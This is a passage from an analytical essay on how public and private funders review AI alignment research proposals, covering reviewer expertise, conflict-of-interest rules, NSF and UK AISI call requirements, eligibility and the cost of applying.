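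Wentworth's theory fits grant review better than it fits science as a whole in one respect, because a panelist's score normally counts as much as a more famous colleague's. But program officers choose the panelists, and they tend to choose established academics, who are not the median researchers in their fields.

### Whether anyone can recognize good alignment work

The claim that alignment has no reliable signal of progress is true of only part of the field. One commenter in the 2023 discussion pointed out that interpretability (the study of how neural networks work internally) and experiments on trained agents get fairly good feedback from results. They added that machine learning is an enormous field that still makes progress even though, as far as they knew, it is largely publicly funded. They suggested this may be because experiments provide feedback and leading conferences reject about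 three quarters of papers.

Wentworth replied that the dangerous problems are the ones with bad feedback, because if people can see a failure coming, they can probably stop it without much research. This is a reasonable answer for conceptual alignment work and for failures that appear only in future systems. But it narrows the claim, since mainstream reviewers could then be good judges of a large share of alignment proposals.

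One commenter raised a harder objection, asking whether Wentworth was saying that nobody can tell good alignment research from bad and, if somebody can, why private funders would be better at it than public ones. Alignment may be harder to check than other subjects. Another commenter contrasted it with mathematics, where a reader can follow a proof and be sure it is valid. An alignment paper can contain valid mathematics and still have nothing to do with real AI systems. Checking can also be much harder than producing. In an example that a commenter credited to Wentworth, it is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop.

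All of this makes alignment proposals hard to judge for specialists as well as mainstream reviewers, so the first step of the critics' argument is a reason to distrust every panel's scores. To conclude that mainstream reviewers are worse, the critics need some evidence that specialists can predict which alignment projects will succeed. That evidence is hard to get in a field without a signal of progress.

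One commenter on the median researcher problem argued that planetary science remains intellectually sound even though it gets little evidence beyond what occasional space missions provide. The commenter attributed this to the public having little stake in the answers, and said nutrition research suffers because people badly want to know what to eat. By that reasoning, alignment research is likely to suffer too, because companies, governments and the public all have a stake in whether AI is safe.

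### Public and private funders as judges

Wentworth argued against public money in particular because a politician is ultimately in charge of it and will either spread it around for political reasons or defer to the field's consensus experts, which again gives weight to the median researcher's views. He thought private funders of alignment could pick more useful work because they had generally understood the problem well enough to take it seriously before it was fashionable.

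A commenter replied that universities support many kinds of specialized, long-term research that politicians don't understand. This seems right, and politicians rarely choose the reviewers. At NSF, a program officer chooses them, and AISI planned for its own research sponsors to screen Alignment Project proposals first. A public funder can therefore employ people who know the subject. Many funders may still rely on mainstream experts by default, but Wentworth's claim that they have no alternative is wrong.

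In another reply, a commenter pointed to France, which has an unusually large number of permanent, publicly funded research posts for its population. The commenter credited these posts with much of France's success in pure mathematics, citing its 13 of 66 Fields Medals, the subject's best-known prize, against 15 for the United States. The commenter added that Wentworth's research is much closer to mathematics than to cancer research.

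The 2026 awards have made that count out of date, and Asia Times argued after the announcement that such medals are a poor guide to a country's current science policy because they come so late. The posts are also under pressure. Times Higher Education's *French science ‘on worrying trajectory’ after budget cuts* (2026) quotes Claire Mathieu, a research director at the French National Centre for Scientific Research, as saying that universities are having to replace permanent staff with temporary hires.

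Even so, the French example is good evidence that public money doesn't have to harm an abstract field. It is weaker evidence about reviewers, because a mathematician with a permanent post doesn't need a panel's approval for each new idea, and mathematicians can check one another's proofs. The example arguably supports the critics a little, since the French system works partly by sparing researchers the kind of review the critics complain about.

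The commenter who defended universities also doubted that private funders judged proposals carefully. Based on personal observation and conversations with funders, the commenter believed that most AI safety funding decisions rested on superficial markers and that grantmakers seldom examined technical details. The commenter thought that spreading the money more evenly, with less selection, would probably not be much worse.

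The same discussion contains some support for this. One commenter calculated that in 2022 Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants averaging about $1.3 million, while the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller private funder, made 135 averaging $38,000. The two kinds of grant probably take similar effort to process, so a well-known organization might find it easier to get $1 million than an unknown individual would to get $10,000. Another participant thought the real divide was between applicants whom grantmakers already knew and everyone else. Critics attribute a similar preference for familiar track records to academic panels, though the panels are familiar with different people.

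*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* describes a more demanding job. Grantmakers who actively seek out projects have to form their own views on which threats matter most, which smaller problems deserve priority and who is already working on them. But a description of what good grantmakers do isn't evidence of what most of them manage, and private funders have few people to do this work, as the title of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* indicates. Nobody can therefore assume that specialist funders choose better than mainstream panels, though none of this shows that they choose worse.

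### Work under the streetlight

The claim that reviewers favor measurable problems is easier to accept. Even people who wanted NSF to fund AI safety planned for this preference. When commenters worried about vague grants, Murphy suggested asking NSF to support only mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behavior by its internal parts. Murphy thought concrete, empirical research would be harder to derail than theoretical work. If applicants stop sending conceptual proposals because they expect reviewers to handle them badly, the bias won't appear in reviewers' scores.

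But alignment research may move toward easier problems even without mainstream reviewers. *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), a later essay by Wentworth, begins with the joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Wentworth had hoped that alignment would stop being preparadigmatic, but he now called that hope "basically dead" because researchers had gathered around the problems that were easiest to work on. Many alignment researchers disagree. If he is right, this happened in a field that relied mostly on private money, most of which came directly or indirectly from Open Philanthropy, according to commenters in 2023. Specialist funders and the researchers themselves must then have moved toward easier problems with little influence from academic panels.

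### Early grants and later reviewers

The last step, in which winners become reviewers, is plausible because program officers need reviewers and past winners are easy to find. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Action* described how this could slow the field down. In this scenario, mainstream academics adopt the current way of thinking about alignment, and their numbers make it hard to replace. Another year outside academia might have produced a better approach that solved the problem two years sooner. The commenter put the chance of something similar at 6% or more. The reply was that extra money was much more likely to speed up the research, and that bringing in many more very intelligent people was worth the risk.

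According to a related argument on LessWrong, the first applicants will shape what officials think AI safety is. Governments will soon want to look strong on AI safety but won't know what to fund. Charities that already know how to win government grants will apply first, perhaps to teach people about the misuse of AI or to test systems for bias. Alignment proposals that arrive later will seem strange next to these projects. On this view, alignment researchers should apply early, even though the forms are long and the chances of funding are poor.

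This argument assumes that tests for bias are worth less than alignment research, which a fairness researcher would dispute. The claim about taste can be considered separately. In an email that Murphy quoted, the researcher Shiri Dori-Hacohen said that coordinated responses had led NSF to choose disinformation as a Convergence Accelerator topic for 2021, which brought in $9 million and many later opportunities. If she was right, outsiders can influence what NSF funds, and one success can lead to others. But she was a participant, and her own research received some of the money. Her account also concerns the choice of topics, which happens before reviewers score any proposals.

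AISI's early awards, however, evidently didn't determine what it funded later. Its Systemic AI Safety Grants had little to do with alignment, but it followed them with the Alignment Project. AISI has alignment researchers on its staff, though, and the first applicants might have more influence on a funder that has none.

### How much one reviewer can matter

The choice of a single reviewer could decide an award. Suppose five reviewers score two proposals from 1 to 9, with 9 the best. One is for alignment research and the other is for an incremental improvement to an established method.

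| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C | Reviewer D | Reviewer E | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment proposal | 9 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6.0 |
| Incremental proposal | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6.8 |

The funder can afford one project, so it funds the incremental proposal. If the program officer had replaced Reviewer C with an alignment specialist who gave the alignment proposal a 9, that proposal's mean score would have been 7.0, and the funder would have chosen it instead.

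The example assumes that the funder ranks proposals by mean score, that discussion doesn't change anyone's mind, and that the program officer follows the ranking. It also assumes that the specialist, like Reviewer C, gives the incremental proposal a 7. If the specialist gave it an 8 instead, the two proposals would tie, and at 9 the incremental proposal would win again. The result also depends on the specialist being very enthusiastic about the alignment proposal, since giving it an 8 would only produce a tie.

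Replacing one of *n* reviewers changes the mean score by the difference between the new score and the old one, divided by *n*. A five-point difference moves the mean by 1.0 with five reviewers, but by 2.5 with two reviewers, the minimum NSF now requires.

Changing reviewers can also lower the alignment proposal's mean, which would fall to 5.0 if a specialist who disliked the approach replaced Reviewer A and gave it a 4. If Reviewer C had found a real flaw, replacing that reviewer would lead the funder to a worse decision.

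### What applicants have reported

The critics' case would be much stronger if rejected applicants had published reviews showing that reviewers plainly misunderstood their proposals. A brief search found no such first-hand account from an alignment researcher turned down by a public funder.

The closest evidence is second-hand. In the discussion of Murphy's proposal, Oliver Habryka, who later worked on a private grant program called Lightspeed Grants, wrote that he had talked to several people at AI alignment and related organizations who had accepted money from NSF or other government funders. He thought all of them regretted it, and said they had found it badly distorted their research. He named none of them and quoted no reviews. They had also all won grants, so their experience concerns what happens after an award. It could support the view that public funders pull alignment research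 toward other goals, but it can't show that reviewers reject good proposals.

The case currently rests on argument and analogy. Studies of how reviewers treat novel proposals in other fields, and surveys of what machine-learning researchers think about alignment, can test parts of it indirectly. The lack of published rejections is only weak evidence against the critics. Researchers may not want to publicize a failure or annoy a funder they hope to approach again. There may also have been few rejections to report, if a participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Action* was right that AI safety was almost entirely privately funded in 2022.

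## The case for mainstream academic reviewers

Mainstream reviewers can be useful to a funder even if they know less about alignment than specialists do. They come from outside a small field, so they are less likely to share its assumptions or to have worked with the applicants. Critics have a reply to each argument for using mainstream reviewers, but some are much stronger than others.

### Errors that a small field shares

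Suppose a proposal contains a technical mistake, and each of three reviewers has an even chance of missing it. If their blind spots are independent, all three will miss the mistake one time in eight. If they learned the subject from the same papers and have identical blind spots, they will all miss it half the time. Replacing one of them with an outsider who is no better at spotting mistakes, but whose blind spots are independent of theirs, lowers this to one time in four.

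Alignment researchers borrow many of their tools from other fields, so reviewers from those fields can check much of their work. A statistician may see that an experiment has too few runs to support its conclusion, and a formal-methods researcher may notice that a proof assumes the hardest part of what it claims to show.

Mainstream review can also miss an error that several papers share. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses against maliciously altered inputs that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted. Seven relied on the same effect, which made them look stronger than they were. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. They specialized in attacking such systems, so they knew the subject well and had good reason to look for faults. A reviewer from a distant field would also have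 had reason to look for faults, but probably would not have known the subject as well.

The argument is also weaker for conceptual alignment work, where the most likely mistake is a bad assumption about future AI systems. Outsiders have no special skill at spotting these assumptions, and they may raise an objection that the field answered years ago. Without a specialist on the panel, nobody could tell them so. This is a good reason to include a specialist, but not to exclude outsiders. NSF (2019) recruits both specialists and generalists.

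### Precise claims and public money

Public funders have to account for their spending to taxpayers, who did not choose to contribute. In some fields they can do this with numbers. Under one US system for funding homelessness services, for example, a housing program could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised. Independent judges scored the criteria that couldn't be counted, and the administrators published the results.

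Progress on alignment can't be counted in units, which makes precise claims more important. If a team promises to detect a planted goal in 80% of its test models and manages 30%, everyone can see that it fell short. But a funder may never learn whether a project to clarify the nature of agency succeeded, or whether to support the same people again.

Private donors have less need to answer to outsiders. *Some ways I think about evaluating grant applications*, an essay by someone who evaluates grants for private donors, calls it inappropriate for a "peanut gallery" of observers to tell donors what their values should be. Taxpayers have a much better claim to be heard by public funders, since the money is theirs.

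The critics' best reply is that rigor about the wrong question doesn't protect public money. A project can meet every milestone, report its uncertainty honestly and still produce no useful knowledge about controlling a dangerous system. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* makes this complaint about a private funder, criticizing Open Philanthropy for supporting academics whose work, in the reviewer's opinion, cannot scale to strong superintelligence. It also argues that researchers have to "do better than science", because nobody can run an experiment to find out whether an AI system strong enough to take over would kill them.

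A panel that looked only at rigor and feasibility could choose the project less likely to produce something useful. Suppose one project has a 90% chance of answering its question, but only a 5% chance that the answer will matter for safety. A second has a 20% chance of answering its question and a 50% chance that the answer will matter. The second is more than twice as likely to produce something useful (10% against 4.5%), but the panel would choose the first.

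But reviewers can use a project's plan and team to estimate its chance of producing an answer. The chance that the answer will matter is harder to estimate, because it depends on what future AI systems are like, and people who have thought hard about that disagree widely. If the second project's answer had only a 20% chance of mattering, the first project would narrowly be the better choice. The critics are right in principle, but their reply does little to help a public funder tell an important vague proposal from an unimportant one.

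### Reviewers who know the applicants

The strongest argument for outside reviewers is probably their independence. *Money, taste, dealflow, hustle, trust*, an essay on LessWrong, attributes the mutual trust in the AI safety community partly to the community being small and "socially interwoven", and predicts that this trust won't survive much growth.

The Long-Term Future Fund has the advantages and disadvantages of reviewers who are close to the field. In *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, the fund describes itself as one of the biggest funders of technical AI safety, particularly for early-stage researchers outside universities. Its part-time grantmakers usually include people working in the field, which is very close to what the critics want from NSF. But such people are likely to know many of the applicants as colleagues, rivals or friends. The managers listed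 in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* included Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind LessWrong, and Linchuan Zhang, then a senior researcher at Rethink Priorities. Grantmakers with these ties may judge applicants fairly, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a decision was based on knowledge of the field or on friendship.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another private funder of AI safety, has its evaluators disclose possible conflicts of interest, and the other evaluators vote on whether the person should step aside. This is a sensible compromise, because excluding everyone with a conflict might leave too few people who understand a proposal, although the people voting may have similar ties. The writer Zvi, in *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*, noted that most of the money in one round went to organizations that explicitly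 identified with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He thought the fund had applied its own framework unusually well, but accepted that people who reject the framework might still be horrified by the result. A count of grants isn't enough to tell whether this pattern reflects merit, personal ties or shared beliefs.

Critics can fairly reply that academics have interests too, since more NSF spending on alignment may leave less for the reviewers' own subfields, and ordinary conflict rules don't treat competition between fields as a conflict. But an academic reviewer usually has little to gain from any particular alignment proposal succeeding or failing, which is less often true of a specialist who has worked with the applicants.

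### What critics of specialist funders say

If a public funder replaced its academic reviewers with people from AI safety organizations, it might make decisions much as private AI safety funders do now. Those funders have also drawn detailed criticism.

A June 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum criticized how AI safety funders choose projects. The poster had led the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group that had just run out of money after several AI safety funders turned it down. The poster looked up the AI safety grantmaking staff at five funders and found nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation. The rejection letters contained no scores or benchmarks. The poster concluded that the funders chose projects by informal, subjective methods and probably favored research over advocacy because most of their staff had research backgrounds. Critics of NSF similarly suspect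 its reviewers of favoring work like their own, but the reviewers in this case are AI safety insiders.

The poster had sent a draft to the funders, and some of their staff replied. One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund said that no functioning fund had formalized criteria, and that his own fund deliberately included people with different principles. Elsewhere on the forum, a fund manager had compared grantmaking to investing in start-ups. He preferred to judge from his own understanding of the problem whether a plan would work, because applicants can learn to satisfy a scoring system without doing anything valuable. Another respondent said that very few qualified people want to make grants full time, and that a funder has to spend a lot of time vetting even someone who will work ten hours a week.

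The poster then asked whether experienced grantmakers from other fields could do the job full time and leave technical questions to part-time advisers. NSF already divides the work roughly this way, between program officers and outside reviewers.

Some specialist funders do have written criteria. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on AI governance has a section on them, as the poster acknowledged. The ARM Fund, which aims to reduce risks from AI, lists track record and a clear theory of change (an account of how the project would reduce the risk) in *Our grantmaking process*. At the Long-Term Future Fund, one manager rates an application from −5 to +5, others may add ratings, and the fund approves it if the average is high enough.

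The poster objected that funders didn't assign points to each criterion or explain how they had applied it. NSF's general criteria have no point values either, but NSF applicants can read their reviews and respond to them in a new application.

The *Opinionated Review* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that Open Philanthropy relies too heavily on "legible signals", meaning evidence of quality that others can easily recognize, such as credentials. It recommends hiring some of the very few people who can judge conceptual research on its technical merit. Critics say almost exactly the same of mainstream panels, but Open Philanthropy has specialized in AI risk for years.

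Some funders also replied to this review. A staff member at Manifund, which gives individuals budgets to award as grants, asked people to judge those individuals by their grants rather than by a general impression of them. A grantmaker at Longview, which advises wealthy donors, agreed that there was little public evidence of its usefulness. He offered to share more with people who were seriously considering giving over $100,000 to AI safety or closely advising someone who was, a restriction that a public funder could hardly adopt.

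Both complaints could be true of the same funder, even though they sound contradictory. A grantmaker without time to follow a technical argument may decide informally and use credentials as a shortcut.

There is some evidence that AI safety grantmakers are short of time. Julian Hazell, who had recently left Coefficient Giving (the new name of Open Philanthropy), estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He regularly saw his employer reject or delay plausible proposals because its staff had no time to evaluate them properly. The job advertisement in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says a new recruit would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. NSF planned to spend less than that on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems over two years.

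Specialist funders judge applicants as well as their ideas. According to *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker*, when a fund rejects a project after serious consideration, it usually does so because it doubts that the applicant is right for the work, though the fund's poor vetting is sometimes to blame.

Neither critic is neutral, since one had lost funding and the other had helped several projects raise money and wanted more support for conceptual research. The forum post is also mainly about policy advocacy, so it is weaker evidence about how funders treat alignment research. Even so, specialist funders probably have some of the faults that critics attribute to public panels, though nobody has shown that they have them to the same degree.

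### How conflict rules reduce the supply of specialists

NSF could recruit more alignment specialists, but its conflict rules might exclude many of them. NSF's *Exhibit II-2* bars people from reviewing a proposal if they, their spouse or their employer has a financial interest in the outcome. NSF may also exclude an applicant's current or former collaborators, doctoral advisers and former doctoral students. Connections to an organization involved in the proposal, such as a recent job or an honorarium, can also disqualify a reviewer. NSF can waive any of these rules.

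To help staff find such connections, NSF requires the senior people on a proposal to submit a list of their professional contacts. Indiana University (2025) tells its researchers to include doctoral advisers and advisees, everyone they have collaborated or written papers with in the previous 48 months, and recent contacts from journals' editorial boards. NSF's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) specifies that every co-author counts, however junior, but that people who only attended the same conference do not.

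Suppose a proposal has four senior researchers, and each has published with ten different people in the past four years. Counting the applicants themselves, NSF might have to exclude 44 people as reviewers. A field with 6,000 qualified reviewers would still have 5,956 available, but a field with 60 would have only 16, and some of those might decline or be applying for the same grant.

The figure of 60 is only an illustration. It matches the top of Hazell's estimate for grantmakers, and there are more alignment researchers than that. But program officers usually want experienced reviewers, and some empirical alignment papers create dozens of conflicts each because they have dozens of authors. In practice the lists would overlap, which would leave more people available.

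The supply of potential reviewers with AI safety expertise is growing. MATS, a program that trains people for careers in AI safety, had five fellows in its first cohort and now takes around 100 in each of several cohorts a year. It reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full time on AI safety and security. But many of them are new to research, and those who publish with their mentors will have conflicts of interest with those mentors for the next four years.

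NSF's methods of finding reviewers may help only a little. For example, program officers look at a proposal's references. An alignment proposal would presumably cite other alignment researchers, which should help the officer find some specialists. In a small field, though, applicants have often worked with the people they cite.

NSF's exhibit also doesn't list a shared private funder as a conflict, although a reviewer who relies on grants from the same funder as the applicant may hesitate to criticize a project that the funder likes. NSF could therefore exclude a specialist for writing one paper with an applicant three years ago, yet accept another whose salary comes from the applicant's main supporter. Mainstream academics are much less likely to share a private funder with the applicant, which is an advantage for a public funder.

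A panel may therefore lack specialists even though the program officer wanted them, because those without conflicts of interest were too busy. If so, the critics could achieve more by asking NSF for conflict-of-interest waivers than by asking it to change its opinion of alignment.

### Bringing established researchers into the field

The shortage would ease if more established researchers took up alignment, and reviewing proposals might encourage them to. In its guidance for the Alignment Project, UK AISI wrote that the problem will need researchers from many fields "who may have never considered this topic before". A professor who reads a dozen alignment proposals learns what the open problems are and may see one that suits their field's methods. Universities may also give more credit for a grant that respected academics have reviewed, which would make alignment a safer choice for researchers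 who need a permanent job.

Even if only one in 20 of the 150 or so external reviewers for the Systemic AI Safety Grants later worked on AI safety, the field would gain seven or eight experienced people. But this is speculation, because reviewers could just as easily dislike the proposals and never return to the subject.

Critics would also worry about what the newcomers choose to study. Some may relabel research they were already doing, as Larks predicted of NSF in 2022. The *Opinionated Review* raises a similar concern about the Alignment Project. The project's research priorities seemed to the reviewer to mostly avoid the hard part of alignment, though the reviewer had seen few of its grants.

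A better objection is that a funder can recruit established researchers without letting them screen proposals, as UK AISI planned to do in the Alignment Project. The money and the invitation to apply may have attracted the project's economists and mathematicians more than a chance to review would have. But someone still had to judge whether the economics in Bergemann and Morris's proposal was sound, and probably few alignment specialists could have done that without an economist's help.

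## The case that entry rules and call texts matter more than reviewers

Reviewers' expertise matters only for proposals that reach them. A third explanation of who wins funding is that funders' rules and calls exclude, reshape or discourage many alignment proposals before any reviewer sees them. A company can't lead a proposal to a program open only to universities and nonprofits. A theorist may add an experiment because the application form requires one. A nonprofit with three employees may decide not to spend a month writing a proposal for a grant it probably won't win.

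If entry rules and call texts are the main problem, changing the reviewers would make little difference. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program is a useful test because the full call is public and covers several of alignment researchers' concerns.

### What NSF asked for

NSF wanted to prevent systems from competently pursuing unintended objectives, but also less obvious failures, such as reporting unjustified confidence on unfamiliar data. It also said that safety may require new ways to inspect and interpret "the internal logic of learned models" to find behavior that external testing would miss, which is a fair description of interpretability research. Projects could study general-purpose models as well as robots and medical software. NSF ruled out projects that would make systems safer only as a side effect of making them more accurate, which should have discouraged some of the relabeling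 that Larks had predicted.

NSF also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. This ruled out a large part of mainstream robustness research, including most work on maliciously altered inputs, so the topics didn't simply favor established fields. The exclusion may also have ruled out some alignment research, such as work on hidden goals that an attacker has planted in a model.

The required format suited alignment research less well. Each project description could run to 15 pages and needed separate sections headed Components, Rationale, Safety Plan and Validation. NSF said it would return without review any proposal that lacked one of these sections. Applicants had to define safety "end-to-end", for the whole system, in terms of mathematics or measurements. They also had to identify the assumptions about its environment under which the system would be safe, and plan how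 to validate their methods. For grants above $800,000, the validation had to include experiments on an actual learning-enabled system.

### Two proposals on the same form

Suppose one applicant wants to make a delivery robot detect pedestrians reliably in fog, and another wants to define what it would mean for a very capable AI agent to accept correction from its operators. The table shows how each might complete the four sections.

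| Section | Robustness proposal | Conceptual alignment proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Components | A camera, a neural network that detects pedestrians and a controller that brakes | No existing system; a present-day AI agent and its human operator stand in for future ones |
| Rationale | The robot misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000 encounters | The agent never acts to prevent its operators from correcting it, though what counts as preventing them is the research question |
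| Safety Plan | Assumes a minimum visibility and a maximum speed; software generates foggy scenes to test the detector | Assumes operators know when to intervene; software checks the definition in very simple decision problems |
| Validation | Simulated encounters, then a robot on a closed course | Experiments with small agents, which may reveal little about more capable ones |

The robustness applicant can calculate how much testing the claim needs. If the robot misses a pedestrian with probability *p* in each independent encounter, the chance of no misses in *n* encounters is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is one in 10,000, this chance falls below 5% after about 30,000 encounters. So 30,000 simulated encounters without a miss would support the claim with 95% confidence, if the simulation is realistic.

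The conceptual applicant can't do a similar calculation, because nobody can sample the situations a future AI system will face. The applicant could still fill in every section, since NSF accepted mathematical definitions of safety. But the applicant would have to give the definition at the start, when finding it is the goal of the project. The experiments would also take up money and pages without testing the main idea. Some theorists would probably turn the proposal into an experimental project, and others wouldn't apply.

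An empirical alignment proposal would fit NSF's format much better. A team studying the CoinRun agent could define safety as reaching the coin in 99% of levels, specify the class of levels, and validate its method by moving the coin. The format therefore disadvantaged conceptual alignment work more than alignment research in general.

This makes the explanation hard to separate from reviewer bias, which should also hurt conceptual proposals most. They are even harder to separate because NSF told reviewers to use the contents of the four sections as additional criteria. A reviewer who gave the conceptual proposal a low score for its validation plan would be following instructions, and an alignment specialist who applied the same criteria might give it the same score.

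The critics could reply that the criteria reflect the views of whoever wrote them. NSF staff presumably drafted the call, perhaps with suggestions from Open Philanthropy. If the drafters' idea of rigor came from formal methods and the engineering of physical systems, mainstream standards could have shaped the awards through the call's criteria, regardless of who reviewed the proposals. The critics would then be partly right about the cause, but changing the reviewers would not fix the problem.

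UK AISI gave applicants to the Alignment Project more freedom. The short first application form had no validation section, and AISI told prospective applicants that it had no preference between theoretical and empirical studies. It also welcomed nontechnical proposals that fit its priorities.

### Obstacles outside universities

The legal rules on who may apply are the easiest obstacle to identify. NSF's call was open to accredited US universities and colleges, and to US nonprofits "directly associated with educational or research activities". An American safety nonprofit that publishes research could probably have qualified. Companies and foreign nonprofits couldn't lead a proposal, but their employees could apparently join one as consultants or unpaid collaborators.

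NSF also limited each investigator to one proposal per deadline, even as a consultant. The rule was presumably meant to keep the number of applications manageable, but in a small field it also meant that an alignment specialist who advised one university team couldn't advise another.

The Alignment Project also accepted companies, but UK AISI said they might receive investment in exchange for equity, while universities and nonprofits would typically receive grants. British subsidy law could also make an enterprise ineligible if it had received more than £315,000 in certain public grants over three fiscal years. AISI said this limit generally doesn't apply to nonprofits but might apply to one that sells services on a market, so a nonprofit that sells safety tests to AI companies would need to check.

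Horizon Europe, the EU's main research program, accepts universities, nonprofits and companies, but its standard collaborative projects need at least three independent organizations, each in a different EU member state or country associated with the program. At least one must be in a member state. The European Research Council usually funds a single lead researcher at a host organization in one of these countries. In Canada, the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC), the main public funder of academic science and engineering, generally requires a lead researcher to hold a position at an eligible university or college. Individual calls can differ from these general rules.

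| Program | Who can lead | Location of the lead organization | Partners required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (NSF) | Universities, colleges and research nonprofits | United States | None |
| Alignment Project (AISI) | Universities, nonprofits and companies | Any country | None |
| Horizon Europe collaborative projects | Universities, nonprofits and companies | Normally the EU or an associated country | At least two, from different countries |
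| NSERC's main academic grants | Researchers at eligible universities and colleges | Canada | Usually none |

The differences can greatly affect a particular organization. LawZero, which won an award from the Alignment Project, couldn't have led a proposal to NSF's program because it is in Montreal, and it would not ordinarily qualify for NSERC's main academic grants.

Individual researchers also need a host institution. UK AISI required the lead applicant to have an employment contract with the host organization for the whole grant, which ruled out most PhD students from leading a project. It invited independent researchers to apply and said it would usually pair them with an organization that could manage the money, though this depended on finding a willing host. A researcher who changed universities during the project would lose the grant, because the agreement was with the university.

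Overheads are costs that a project shares with the rest of an organization, such as rent, accounting and legal advice. NSF set no special limit on them in its call. Under general US rules, an organization could negotiate its own overhead rate with the government or claim a standard rate, which was 10% of most direct costs in 2023 and rose to 15% in October 2024. At the 10% rate, a nonprofit with overheads of 30% and a project with $500,000 in direct costs would recover $50,000 of its $150,000 in overheads and have to raise the other $100,000 elsewhere. Large universities have usually negotiated a rate much higher than the standard one.

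For the Alignment Project, UK AISI offered to pay all eligible costs, including overheads that directly support the project. Horizon Europe generally adds a flat 25% to most direct costs. NSF also helped poorer organizations by prohibiting applicants from volunteering to share a project's costs, so a wealthy university couldn't make its proposal more attractive by adding its own money.

Payment in arrears may be a more serious problem for a small organization. UK AISI planned to pay monthly after the work was done, if the recipient had submitted its milestone reports. A one-year project at the Alignment Project's average of roughly £450,000 would cost £37,500 a month. If each payment arrived a month after the claim, the organization would have spent £75,000 before receiving anything. A university can easily cover this, but a new nonprofit might not have the reserves. AISI would consider one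 advance payment in exceptional circumstances, while Horizon Europe usually pays part of a grant at the start.

Working through a larger partner can solve some of these problems. But UK AISI pays only the host organization, which distributes the money and takes responsibility for its collaborators. A university might hesitate to take responsibility for a nonprofit it hardly knows. Under the Horizon rule, somebody also has to find partners in other countries and divide the work and money among them.

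Some rules could favor safety organizations over universities. AISI wanted projects to begin within about two weeks of a signed agreement, which is easier for a nonprofit with researchers already on staff than for a professor who still has to hire a postdoc. Several people raised this problem in questions to AISI, which agreed to allow time for recruitment.

### What an application costs

People discussing whether safety organizations should seek government grants often cite two figures for the time a proposal takes. One is 34 working days, and the other is 116 hours for the lead applicant and 55 for the co-applicants.

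*On the time spent preparing grant proposals* (Herbert, Barnett and colleagues, 2013) surveyed people who had applied to Australia's main medical research funder in March 2012. Its analysis covered 285 researchers who had submitted 632 proposals. Members of a research team spent a combined average of 38 working days on a new proposal and 28 on a resubmitted one, or 34 overall. The lead researcher's share was 27 days for a new proposal and 21 for a resubmission.

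The Australian forms were unusually long. Herbert and colleagues put a proposal at 80 to 120 pages, of which only nine held the key scientific information. An NSF proposal, with up to 15 pages of project description plus budgets and other documents, probably took less work, and AISI's short first form must have taken far less.

The figures in hours come from *To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015), a survey of 113 astronomers and 82 psychologists at US institutions. Respondents reported on their latest proposal to NSF, NIH or NASA, so the survey is a better guide to NSF. The 55 hours are the total for all co-applicants. Adding the lead applicant's 116 hours gives 171 hours, or about 21 eight-hour days. The answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 97 hours for lead applicants.

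Both surveys relied on researchers' memories, and neither included AI researchers. Neither found that proposals that took longer were more likely to succeed. There is also some evidence that the time applicants spend depends on what the funder asks for. *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* describes a small Australian health program with short forms and small grants, typically around AU$65,000, where applicants spent about seven days on average.

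Costs like these fall mainly on applicants. *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review* (Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) estimates, from a survey of people involved with two British public funders, including EPSRC, that applying and reviewing together cost the equivalent of 13% of the money awarded. Applicants bore 89% of this. Only 11% of the people contacted responded, so the estimate is uncertain. The paper also cites a study of Horizon 2020, Horizon Europe's predecessor, in which applicants spent 27 days on a single-stage application and 43 on one with several stages.

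For a small organization, the expected time spent per grant won matters more than the time spent on one application. This expected time is the time per application divided by the chance of success. If each application takes 21 days and has a 20% chance of success, a team would spend an average of 105 days for each grant it wins. For a team of two, with about 460 working days a year between them, that is nearly a quarter of the year's work.

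Newcomers may face much worse odds. Von Hippel and von Hippel had enough data on 50 researchers in the American survey. Of the 35 who had won a grant in the previous three years, 17 won another in 2012, compared with only one of the 15 who had not. At those rates, recent winners would expect to spend about 43 days on proposals for each grant they won, and the others about 315. The sample is tiny, and recent winners may simply write better proposals. But a safety nonprofit considering its first application to a public funder could reasonably decide that its time is better spent applying to a private foundation with a two-page form.

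That decision would not appear in the reviews. However, universities also face the burden of applying, so it can explain a shortage of nonprofits only if nonprofits find it harder to bear or have better alternatives. Both seem likely, since universities have offices that help with grants, and private funders have supported AI safety organizations for years.

### NSF opens the door to independent teams

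In late 2025, NSF announced Tech Labs, an initiative with very different entry rules. It is for full-time research teams with "operational autonomy and milestone-based funding". According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), Caleb Watney of the think tank Institute for Progress had made a similar proposal that August for 25 federally funded independent research organizations called X-Labs.

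NSF later adopted that name and in May 2026 announced up to $1.5 billion for the initiative over ten years, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Plans $1.5B Funding for ‘Breakthrough’ X-Labs Science Partnerships*. In the solicitation, NSF opened the planning phase to "any domestic responsible entity", which includes companies. A team can receive up to $1.5 million for this phase and, if NSF selects it again, up to $50 million a year afterwards.

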